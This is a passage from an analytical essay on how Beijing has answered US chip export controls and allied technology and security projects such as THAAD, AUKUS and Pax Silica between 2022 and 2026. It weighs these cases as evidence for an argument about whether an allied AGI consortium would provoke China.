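2026 provided less of that evidence than the friendly pictures suggest, because the US could easily take back most of what it offered. It suspended the affiliates rule but didn't repeal it, and the truce runs for only a few more weeks. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A government would say that whether it wanted only to keep its lead or to keep China behind for good. Strong evidence would be a concession that a government pursuing containment would hate to make, such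 as repealing the affiliates rule or putting limits on future chip controls into law.

Concessions like these could also help the Chinese armed forces, and the new Congress is unlikely to vote for them. This weakens the escalation argument in practice, because a consortium can't displace reassurance that Washington was never going to offer. This objection matters less if Beijing mainly wants to know whether Trump will keep holding back the hawks, since he can reassure Beijing about that without a vote in Congress.

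## How Beijing has answered successive US restrictions

China's answers to US restrictions have ranged from a legal complaint that did the US no harm to rare-earth controls that threatened factories around the world. This range is evidence against a literal reading of premise 3 of the low-provocation argument, which holds that Beijing's response follows from its belief in containment and not from what each American act does. That belief has hardly changed since 2022, so if premise 3 were literally true, China should have answered every restriction in much the same way.

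This weakens premise 3 less than it seems to, because much else changed between 2022 and 2026. China found new ways to hurt the US, the presidency changed hands, and tariffs rose and fell.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

The table gives the main cases, with the days counted from the American act to the Chinese announcement.

| US act | Chinese response | Days between | Cost imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
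| Chip rules, 7 October 2022 | Complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), 12 December 2022 | 66 | Practically none |
| The same rules | Ban on Micron's chips in critical infrastructure, 21 May 2023 | 226 | Put over a tenth of Micron's revenue at risk, by its own estimate |
| The same rules | Export licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 269 | Exports stopped for a month, then partly resumed |
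| Tighter chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Export licences for more types of graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 | Delays and paperwork |
| Equipment and memory controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 | Up to $3.4 billion of American GDP for the first two metals, by a US Geological Survey estimate |
| Affiliates rule, issued 29 September 2025 | Rare-earth controls with worldwide reach, 9 October 2025 | 10 | Potentially very large, but suspended before most of them took effect |
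| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | 1 | None so far |

The October 2022 rules were the first to cut a whole country off from advanced chips, yet Beijing's only formal answer that year was the WTO complaint. The complaint had little chance of working. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing it. Washington also maintains that the WTO should not judge matters of US national security.

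The two measures of mid-2023 are hard to match with a US action. Both came months before BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, though people often list them as responses to those rules. They fit better with the limits on chipmaking equipment that Japan and the Netherlands adopted that spring and summer. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was also a convenient target, because Chinese and South Korean companies could supply most of what it sold. The graphite licences are the only Chinese measure that came soon after the October rules, and China's commerce ministry said they weren't aimed at any country.

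China's December 2024 minerals ban named the US and came a day after the American controls. China's new regulations on dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses) had taken effect two days earlier, giving officials a new legal tool. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Despite the ban, antimony kept reaching the US through Thailand and Mexico.

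In 2025 Beijing found a stronger way to retaliate. That April, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it put export controls on seven rare earths (VOA, 2026). Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant for several days. The table omits these controls because they were a response to tariffs, but Beijing learned from them how it could respond to chip restrictions. In May, after BIS's warning about Huawei's processors, American officials accused China of holding back rare-earth licences it had promised. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to speed up the licences.

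The controls of 9 October 2025 were broader. They added five more rare earths and required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. They also copied the American affiliates rule by refusing licences to companies at least half owned by a buyer on China's blacklist. Three days later the commerce ministry defended the controls by listing the American measures of the previous few weeks, including the affiliates rule.

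Ten days is very little time to write rules this complicated, so Chinese officials had probably drafted most of them earlier and kept them ready for a suitable occasion. If so, the affiliates rule affected the timing of China's response more than its content, although officials may have added the ownership clause late.

Both sides then backed down. Telegraph India quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirming that Washington suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China pausing its rare-earth controls. China paused only the October controls, its newest threat, and kept the April controls that had already worked.

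### Two answers in June 2026

The best evidence about premise 3 comes from two lesser-known cases. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that exporters needed a licence to ship servers with advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which it described as closing a loophole. Four days later He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said that the US was abusing export controls and urged it to correct its "wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). She announced no countermeasure.

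On 22 June the commerce ministry put ten American companies on its export control list, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods and bars anyone else from passing on such goods made in China. *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called this a response to Washington's expanded list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of America's main hopes for replacing Chinese rare earths. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports that the finance ministry barred 46 American companies from selling to the Chinese government on the same day.

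Beijing answered one US action with words and the other with sanctions, and the two responses came eighteen days apart. Chinese leaders can hardly have changed their minds about containment in that time, and neither the trade truce nor China's control over minerals had changed much, so what the US did must have affected the response.

But Beijing doesn't seem to have matched its responses to the harm. Losing access to Nvidia's best servers probably hurt China more than a longer blacklist did, yet Beijing responded to it less forcefully. The simplest explanation is that Beijing could answer the blacklist with a list of its own at little risk. To answer the chip measure with equal force, it would have had to restrict minerals or rare earths, which would have endangered the truce.

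### The remote-access rule

In November 2026, Beijing faced the same choice with more at stake. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding behind the truce that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals. American officials were already complaining that too few rare-earth magnets were arriving when BIS released the remote-access rule, three days before Xi was to receive Trump in Shenzhen.

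The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" on 17 November. That evening the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and asked Washington to return to consultation. The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the US were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

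The US met the literal terms of that condition within two days, when the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China did nothing. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Xi told Trump that disagreements they couldn't settle at once should be "managed constructively". The ministry may have meant the threat to apply to strict enforcement or to further restrictions, or it may have wanted the threat to be too vague for anyone to say when China should act on it.

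The clearest test came five days later. China had suspended its December 2024 mineral ban for a year, until 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

China's suspension of export controls on strategic metals was a limited concession. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that it covers only the clause that banned sales to the US in general and tightened checks on graphite. China still forbids sales of dual-use goods to the American armed forces. Exporters still need ordinary licences, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out to VOA, and the extension is "only for two months".

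A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, helping to meet a promise from the May summit. Both moves followed Trump's successful campaign to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China, had resigned earlier in the month amid a scandal. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official for East Asia, suspects that Beijing had already planned the extension but announced it a few days early as a signal to Trump. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University disputes that Beijing was rewarding Huang's return. He thinks Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further.

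The truce came under more strain almost immediately. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The rate is in line with what the two governments had agreed, but Washington said the tariff could double if trade talks collapse. China's commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

On 30 November China announced that exports of humanoid and other legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, and this is the closest China has come to retaliating since the remote-access rule. But The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats it as an answer to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The controls apply to every country, and the ministry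 said it had told some trading partners beforehand, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). They also set limits for such things as a robot's weight, speed and operating temperature. All this suggests that officials had been working on the controls well before 16 November.

A few hours after the robot announcement, the three American agencies issued their warning about China's new regulations. China's commerce ministry replied the next day with a long list of grievances. It called the remote-access rule an attempt to suppress China's AI and counted more than 20 hostile measures by the US telecoms regulator alone since the truce began. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reports no new countermeasure.

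By early December Beijing had taken no action that it publicly linked to the remote-access rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Stanley Tang, a fund manager quoted in Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*, expects no serious escalation before then. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard wrote in *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) that both governments are "stockpiling bargaining chips" for the meeting.

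### How much compute the rule affects

Beijing's restraint would mean little if the rule did little damage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. If the rule ended all the renting and nothing replaced it, China would have about two thirds of the forecast compute and would need 50% more to catch up. If its compute doubled every year, an assumption used only for illustration, the loss would set it back by about seven months.

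The actual loss will probably be smaller. The rule's threshold and exceptions leave Chinese companies some rented chips, and they can buy some of the chips they can no longer rent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though Beijing may not have let them in. The effect also depends on enforcement. However, the new licences for five countries could also make smuggling harder.

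Hardly anyone would claim to know these shares to within a few percentage points. Feith's median estimate for smuggled chips was about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, far above the 7% forecast for two years later. Growth in legal and rented chips could explain part of the gap.

Investors thought the rule would help some Chinese companies and hurt others. On 17 November shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9%. Beijing had spent more than a year pushing companies away from Nvidia, so officials who care most about domestic chips may not have minded the rule much. The rule may therefore have provoked Beijing less than one would expect from the compute estimates.

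### Four explanations

Under the strict form of premise 3, Beijing's response depends only on its belief, *R* = *f*(*b*). Defenders of the premise can fall back on a weaker version, *R* = *f*(*b*, *k*), where *k* is circumstances such as China's leverage, the state of the truce and the political calendar. In this version, responses can vary a great deal over the years even though a new American act adds almost nothing. Opponents need *R* = *f*(*b*, *k*, *a*), where the act *a* has its own effect.

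The explanation that most directly contradicts premise 3 is that Beijing is sensitive to each US act. Its two responses in June 2026 and the speed of its December 2024 ban support this explanation. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. But if Beijing retaliated in proportion to the damage, it should have reacted most strongly to the rules of October 2022 and November 2026. It did the US almost no harm in response to either.

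Growing leverage explains the first of those two cases. In 2022 China had a young export control law and little experience using it, but by October 2025 it knew that rare earths could stop American factories. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees the robot controls as part of a systematic effort to find and control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. If leverage is the explanation, Beijing was angry enough to retaliate in 2022 but had no suitable way to do it. This fits the weaker version of premise 3 well, because China's responses would have grown because of its tools, not because of American acts. Growing leverage doesn't explain November 2026, when China had more leverage than ever and chose not to use it.

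Bargaining over the truce explains that choice better. A mineral ban is more useful as a threat while the US still fears it, and China would have lost the tariff relief it had gained by using it. The exchange of October 2025 was plainly a bargain, and the two-month extension, which brought the minerals roughly into line with the rest of the truce, may have been one too. If this is right, Beijing responds to American acts as parts of a package, and can leave a chip rule unanswered because Washington is offering something elsewhere.

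Beijing might also simply be waiting. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's think tank, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while different American agencies worked out what they wanted, and that it still had many options. He put it more diplomatically to the Global Times, describing the extension as "goodwill and flexibility". Xi has his own reasons to avoid a crisis before the 2027 party congress, including a purge that has reached four Politburo members. Delay would also give Chinese chipmakers time. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says the priority is to wean China off the US "within the next two to three years".

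These explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines several. Leverage explains why China could do much more in 2025 than in 2022. The truce then explains most of when Beijing acted and when it held back. Delay adds a reason for accepting the truce. The strict form of premise 3 is inconsistent with this account, but the weaker form might still hold, since only the two cases of June 2026 come close to isolating the effect of the act itself.

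### What would tell them apart

The next few months will offer some evidence. The truce and China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), companies can comment on the remote-access rule until 18 January, so BIS could still soften it. China must decide about the minerals by 27 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold need a licence by 17 February, when the rule should start to have a substantial effect.

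The explanations lead to different expectations:

- If Beijing is sensitive to each act, strict enforcement in February should bring retaliation even if the truce is in good health, and a generous set of licences should prevent it.
- If leverage matters most, Chinese responses should grow as China gains control of more supply chains and shrink as the US finds other suppliers, whatever BIS does.
- If Beijing is bargaining, it should put up with strict enforcement in return for something of similar value, such as lower tariffs, and retaliate over a minor measure if the truce collapses.
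- If Beijing is waiting, it should act after the 2027 congress, or once Chinese chips are good enough, without any new American act to set it off.

In practice the results will probably be harder to interpret. If Beijing retaliated in February after a truce failed, that would fit the sensitivity, leverage and bargaining explanations about equally well. The delay explanation is the hardest to test, because its supporters can always say that the time hasn't come yet.

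The past cases can't settle the matter either. The table contains only five American acts, barely more than the number of explanations, and tariffs were changing during the most informative ones. China's controls of October 2025 came in the same weeks as a dispute over port fees, and Trump answered them by threatening an extra 100% tariff. When the two sides reached a deal, he also halved the tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, so it is impossible to tell how much China conceded over the affiliates rule and how much over the tariffs. When Beijing extended the mineral suspension in November 2026, it knew that a decision on new tariffs was due by the end of the year, and it may have been saving the mineral controls for that.

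Matching each Chinese response to a US act is also partly guesswork. An analyst could count the robot controls as an answer to the July restrictions on robots, to the remote-access rule two weeks earlier or to the tariff plan of the previous week, but the controls may not have been an answer to anything. The choice of cases creates a further bias, because the famous ones are mostly those in which China acted. The diffusion rule of January 2025 and many additions to the Entity List drew only complaints. A table that included all such cases would make Beijing look much less reactive.

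### When Beijing resents an act and waits

A muted response can also follow a large provocation. Suppose Beijing retaliates only when its grievance outweighs what it stands to lose by retaliating. It had little to lose in December 2024, because there was no truce to protect and the Biden administration was about to leave office. It had much more to lose in November 2026, when retaliation could have brought back tariffs and spoiled a summit that Xi was hosting. Beijing's grievance could therefore easily have been greater in 2026, even though it retaliated in 2024 and held back in 2026.

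Supporters of the low-provocation argument therefore can't use November 2026 as evidence that Beijing has stopped caring about new restrictions. The case shows that Chinese leaders will sometimes tolerate a new restriction when they have something to protect. If the truce ends, *K* falls, and grievances that had no effect in November could begin to have one.

Their opponents, by contrast, need independent evidence of a grievance, because they are tempted to treat every quiet week as a sign of hidden anger. So far there is a little. On 1 December the ministry brought up the remote-access rule again when asked about something else. This is weak support, since repeating a complaint involves almost no effort or risk.

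Beijing might also act on a stored grievance through measures that nobody labels as retaliation. On 16 October 2026, it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers large AI models and agents, and would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies outright, according to *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by the South Korean law firm Yulchon. Public comments closed on 15 November, the day before BIS released the remote-access rule. If the final list is stricter than the draft, the rule may be the reason, but Beijing could truthfully say that it started work on the list before the rule came out.

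## How Beijing has answered allied technology and security projects

The US acted alone in imposing most of its restrictions on China. A consortium would also involve allied governments and a signed agreement, and either might make it more provocative than those restrictions. Beijing already calls American recruitment of allies *wéidǔ* (encirclement), and a treaty is harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule.

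In four earlier cases where the US worked with allies, Beijing retaliated hardest over a single missile battery that needed no new treaty. It answered the most formal pact mainly with condemnation. The practical effect on China and how easily Beijing could hurt the ally seem to have mattered more than how many governments signed.

| Case | Legal form | Purpose | What it could do to China | Chinese response |
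|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Dutch chip-equipment controls, 2023 | Separate national rules after an unpublished understanding with the US | Restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines | Hold back its best chip factories within months | Warnings, and probably export licences for two minerals |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | Non-binding declarations | Secure AI supply chains | Little so far, though joint export controls could follow | Words |
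| AUKUS, 2021 | Leaders' announcement, then binding agreements | Nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and shared military technology | Threaten its navy from the 2030s | Condemnation and a campaign at the UN's nuclear agency |
| THAAD, 2016 to 2017 | Deployment under an existing alliance | Defend South Korea against North Korean missiles | Possibly help the US track Chinese missiles | Unofficial sanctions that cost South Korea about 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP |

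### The Japanese and Dutch controls

In January 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch officials agreed in Washington to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, but they did not publish the agreement. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced rules that did not name China. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from 23 July, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines from 1 September.

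Without Dutch and Japanese participation, the American controls of October 2022 would have left Chinese factories able to buy lithography machines from ASML or Nikon, and much of their other equipment from Tokyo Electron. Allied participation therefore made the controls more harmful to China, regardless of how it affected Chinese feelings about encirclement.

Beijing complained directly to the allies. In April 2023 Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart that the US had once suppressed Japan's chip industry, and told him not to help the US do the same to China. The Chinese ambassador in The Hague said the Dutch decision would have consequences. On 3 July, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that it would require licences for gallium and germanium exports. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were the largest buyers of Chinese gallium in 2022.

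The timing suggests a response to the allies, but the announcement may have been meant for US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who was due in Beijing that week. The licence requirement applied to every country, so Beijing could avoid saying whom it was punishing.

Beijing also had a strong reason to respond mildly. Chinese chipmakers wanted the many machines that remained unrestricted, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. A trade war with the Netherlands would have put those deliveries at risk.

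The Dutch got a harsher response two years later. On 30 September 2025 their government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days Beijing blocked exports of chips that Nexperia finished in China, and European carmakers began to run short. No allied project was involved, though the US had issued its affiliates rule a day earlier, which put pressure on the same company. Beijing was evidently willing to hurt a European ally of the US that had acted against a Chinese-owned company and needed something China controlled.

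### AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. Under the first part of the pact, Australia gets nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay submerged far longer than its diesel ones. Under the second, the three countries share other military technology, including AI and quantum systems. They added a binding agreement on naval nuclear secrets within months. Australia has budgeted up to A$368 billion for the submarines over about three decades.

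Of the four cases, AUKUS is the most like a consortium in its formal design. A few close allies agreed to share secrets and build something that none of them would have for years. They left China out, and hardly anyone doubted that they had China in mind.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the AUKUS pact extremely irresponsible and said it would intensify an arms race. China then argued at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that transferring weapons-grade fuel to a country without nuclear weapons would break the non-proliferation treaty. In September 2022, China proposed an IAEA resolution criticizing the pact but withdrew it for lack of support.

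Beijing didn't respond to the AUKUS submarine plan with new trade sanctions on Australia comparable to those already in place. It had restricted barley, wine, coal and other exports worth about A$20 billion a year in 2020, after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China removed the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, while the submarine plan was moving ahead.

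AUKUS shows that Beijing can strongly dislike a formal military pact and still repair relations with one of its members. The later thaw with Australia doesn't prove that Beijing didn't mind the pact, because it also followed a change of government in Canberra. By 2021 Beijing had already used most of the trade weapons against Australia that it could use without badly hurting itself, so it had few left to use in response to AUKUS. The largest was iron ore, and Australia supplied more than 60% of China's iron ore imports.

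### THAAD and its cost to South Korea

On 8 July 2016 the US and South Korea announced that they would deploy one battery of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down missiles as they descend. They said it was to defend against North Korea. They acted under their existing alliance, and Seoul didn't ask its parliament to ratify anything.

Beijing cared mostly about the radar. Its range is several hundred kilometres when it is set up to guide the battery's own interceptors, but extends well into China when it is set up to watch for distant launches. Seoul promised to use only the first setting, but Chinese officials pointed out that the Americans could change it. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, argued that a radar in South Korea could observe Chinese missiles from behind as they flew towards the US. That might help American defences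 tell real warheads from decoys and so weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

Chinese leaders already suspected American motives in February 2016, when the foreign minister, Wang Yi, compared THAAD to a famous sword dance at a banquet, in which the dancer was really trying to kill a guest. If long-standing suspicion made new acts harmless, one more missile-defense battery should have drawn little more than a complaint.

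In February 2017, the retailer Lotte gave up a golf course in South Korea as a site for THAAD, a US missile defense system. Chinese inspectors then closed most of Lotte's roughly 110 supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Chinese officials told travel agencies to stop selling group tours to South Korea. Korean pop stars had concerts in China cancelled, and Korean television series disappeared from Chinese streaming sites. Beijing denied that it had imposed any sanctions.

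Several figures give an idea of the damage:

- Chinese visits to South Korea fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017.
- Hyundai and Kia sold about 36% fewer cars in China, partly because Chinese brands were improving.
- The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year (about $7.5 billion), or 0.5% of GDP.
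- The Bank of Korea put the effect on that year's growth at 0.4 percentage points.

The same institute expected China to lose 1.1 trillion won, or about 0.01% of its GDP. Beijing kept its losses low by choosing its targets carefully. South Korean exports to China still rose by about 14% in 2017, because Chinese factories needed Korean memory chips and officials did not restrict them.

The dispute eased on 31 October 2017. Seoul kept the original THAAD battery but said that it would not add more, join an American missile defence network or form a military alliance with the US and Japan. It described these three positions as existing policy, while Beijing treated them as promises.

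China punished the country that hosted the battery and did almost nothing to the US, which owned it. It could likewise punish one of Washington's partners in a consortium heavily while doing little to the US.

### Pax Silica and the "exclusive groupings"

Pax Silica is the most recent of the four cases and the only one about AI. The US and a handful of partners signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Ten more joined in June 2026, including Germany and the Netherlands, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, and the European Commission signed for the EU. The Standard counted 26 signatories by November.

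American officials have described the plan's purpose in different ways. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said beforehand that AI was "a two-horse race" between the US and China, but in the same interview he called the plan "America centric" and denied that it was a reaction to China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US moves to deepen minerals supply in AI race with China* (2025) reported. The State Department said that it wasn't meant to isolate any country. But Helberg also told Politico that the partners could block the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and stop Beijing from buying ports and transport corridors. 24 Chasa's *В коалиция с 5 държави Тръмп бори монопола на Китай в AI* relayed those remarks, which a reader in Beijing could fairly take as describing encirclement.

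In August 2026 the coalition came closer to asking its members to choose sides. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters, to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft didn't name China, and Reuters couldn't establish when the US would send it or whether the text would change before then.

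Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian gave Beijing's answer on 19 August, saying that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI" (translated in Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports that he also said countries may choose partners according to their own needs. He was defending third countries' right to work with China, which is a good argument to make to governments that haven't yet chosen a side. He did not announce any penalty for governments that had already done so.

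At the same press conference, Lin praised the growth of ties with South Korea, one of the founding signatories, and spoke about Wang Yi's upcoming visit there. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* quotes him on the "successful mutual visits" of the two presidents around the turn of the year. Beijing, which had punished South Korea in 2017 over one radar, hosted its president only weeks after his government signed the Pax Silica declaration.

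The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 went a little further. The US signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department's text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, and calls protecting them "a shared endeavor". The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, doesn't require signatories to restrict any particular export, and doesn't mention China.

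The definition of sensitive technologies is broad, though. It covers technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage", so it goes beyond military denial. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* cites a Financial Times report that the partners would draw up a joint list of technologies to protect from Chinese influence. Such a list could become the basis for joint export controls, which would make the declaration much more important.

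The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the agreement would affect the coming summit between Trump and Xi. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, Mao replied that AI belonged to everyone, and that countries shouldn't divide over it by ideology or form "exclusive groupings". On the summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication. She didn't name the US, threaten a countermeasure or call the declaration containment.

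The Chinese text is slightly sharper. In the version reported by Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, Mao warned against closed and exclusive *xiǎoquānzi*, or "little circles". Chinese officials use this phrase for almost any American-led group, so it is weak evidence of how angry they are about a particular one.

A longer response appeared on 24 November in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. In it, Zhang Mengran accused the US of turning supply chains into tools of strategic competition, and said that those trying to encircle China underestimated its capacity to innovate. Zhang also dismissed the project as weak, citing a Spanish think tank's description of the original Pax Silica declaration as a non-binding political signal. The commentary suggests that at least one writer in the official press cares whether such a pact is binding. Zhang may also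 have been playing down an unwelcome development.

Beijing kept courting the signatories. According to The Standard, the Australian and Singaporean prime ministers met Chinese leaders within days of the signing. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore promoted cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing.

Japan is the exception, but probably because of a dispute over Taiwan rather than Pax Silica. In January 2026, less than a month after Japan signed the Pax Silica declaration, China banned exports of dual-use goods to the Japanese military. The two governments had been quarrelling since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2025* shows that Chinese officials were already pressing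 the issue two weeks before Pax Silica launched.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) also didn't begin as an answer to Pax Silica. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed. China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, wrote in Argumenty i Fakty that a Chinese initiative of October 2023 had already supported an international body for governing AI. Xi launched WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026, seven months after Pax Silica began, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The American coalition may have made Beijing recruit members faster.

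### Whether allies and treaties make it worse

The clearest comparison between an allied act and a unilateral one comes from November 2026, when Washington announced the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday and the remote-access rule the next day. Beijing's opinion of American motives was the same on both days, as were the truce and the approaching summit. Beijing responded to the ten governments' declaration with a general principle, but it responded to the American rule by alleging economic coercion and threatening countermeasures.

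If acting with allies were very provocative in itself, the declaration should have drawn at least as strong a reply as the rule did. However, the rule was going to take computing power away from Chinese companies, while the declaration changed nothing that week. This is more evidence against the strict form of premise 3.

Beijing hasn't consistently punished more formal projects more harshly either. It answered AUKUS, which has treaties and a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, with a diplomatic campaign. It imposed the heaviest sanctions of the four over THAAD, a deployment under an alliance dating from 1953. Non-binding pacts have drawn mostly verbal criticism, but they have also had very little effect on China so far, so their weak legal form may not explain the mild response.

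Allies and treaties could still matter indirectly, by helping to produce effects that Beijing reacts to. The Japanese and Dutch controls hurt China more than American rules alone could have, because Japan and the Netherlands make machines that China can't easily replace. A binding agreement can also make a capability more credible, since it is harder for the next president to abandon.

### Why some allies are punished and others are not

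Before deploying THAAD in South Korea, the US had already stationed the same type of radar in Japan, in 2006 and 2014. China objected to the second radar but imposed no sanctions comparable to those on South Korea, so the THAAD case does not prove that Beijing punishes capabilities. Li's argument about the viewing angle could explain part of the difference in China's response. South Korea was also easier to hurt and more likely to give way.

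A simple model separates these explanations. Suppose Beijing punishes an ally when *qV* > *K*, where *q* is the chance that punishment will change the ally's policy, *V* is the value of that change to China, and *K* is what China would lose by punishing. A dangerous capability raises *V*, but Beijing may also punish because *q* is high or *K* is low, and neither is much evidence of how provoked it is.

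In South Korea, *q* looked high. Parliament had impeached President Park Geun-hye in December 2016, and the favourite to replace her, Moon Jae-in, had criticised the deployment. *K* was low because Chinese tourists could go elsewhere and Chinese shoppers had other supermarkets. In Australia, both main parties supported AUKUS, and the best remaining target was iron ore, which Chinese steelmakers needed. Beijing may therefore have seen no point in new sanctions, even if it thought the submarines at least as threatening as the radar.

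Beijing's quiet response to Pax Silica is ambiguous for the same reason. *V* is probably small, because China would gain little by persuading a country to leave a non-binding declaration. But punishing 25 governments at once would also be expensive, and it would help Washington argue that they needed protection from Chinese coercion.

Other responses are harder to see than sanctions. China had about 350 nuclear warheads in early 2021 and about 600 four years later, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Many analysts think American missile defences are one reason for the build-up, but nobody can say how many of the added warheads were built in response to THAAD. A government that arms itself in response to an allied project may not say so, and the build-up could take a decade to show.

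None of these projects aimed to build AGI. Pax Silica concerns the supplies that AI depends on, and the AI work under AUKUS is meant to improve particular military systems. The submarines and the radar could make a war more dangerous for China, but neither could have given the US and its allies a decisive strategic advantage.

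## Whether Chinese leaders think AGI would be decisive

Premise 4 of the low-provocation argument treats a consortium as one more act of the same kind. Whether Beijing would agree depends on what Chinese leaders think AGI could do. If they see AI mainly as a way to raise productivity, an allied project would look to them like a better-funded Pax Silica, but if they think AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it would look like an attempt to dominate them.

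AGI would be decisive only if it were far more capable than today's systems and its owner could control it, keep a lead long enough to use it, and turn that lead into power over other states. Chinese writers often expect one of these conditions to be met but doubt another, so they may call AI enormously important without considering it decisive.

### AI as an industrial technology

China's main AI policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Cowhig describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The name echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for spreading the internet in much the same way. The numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 concern how widely people and companies use AI, and none requires a model of any particular ability.

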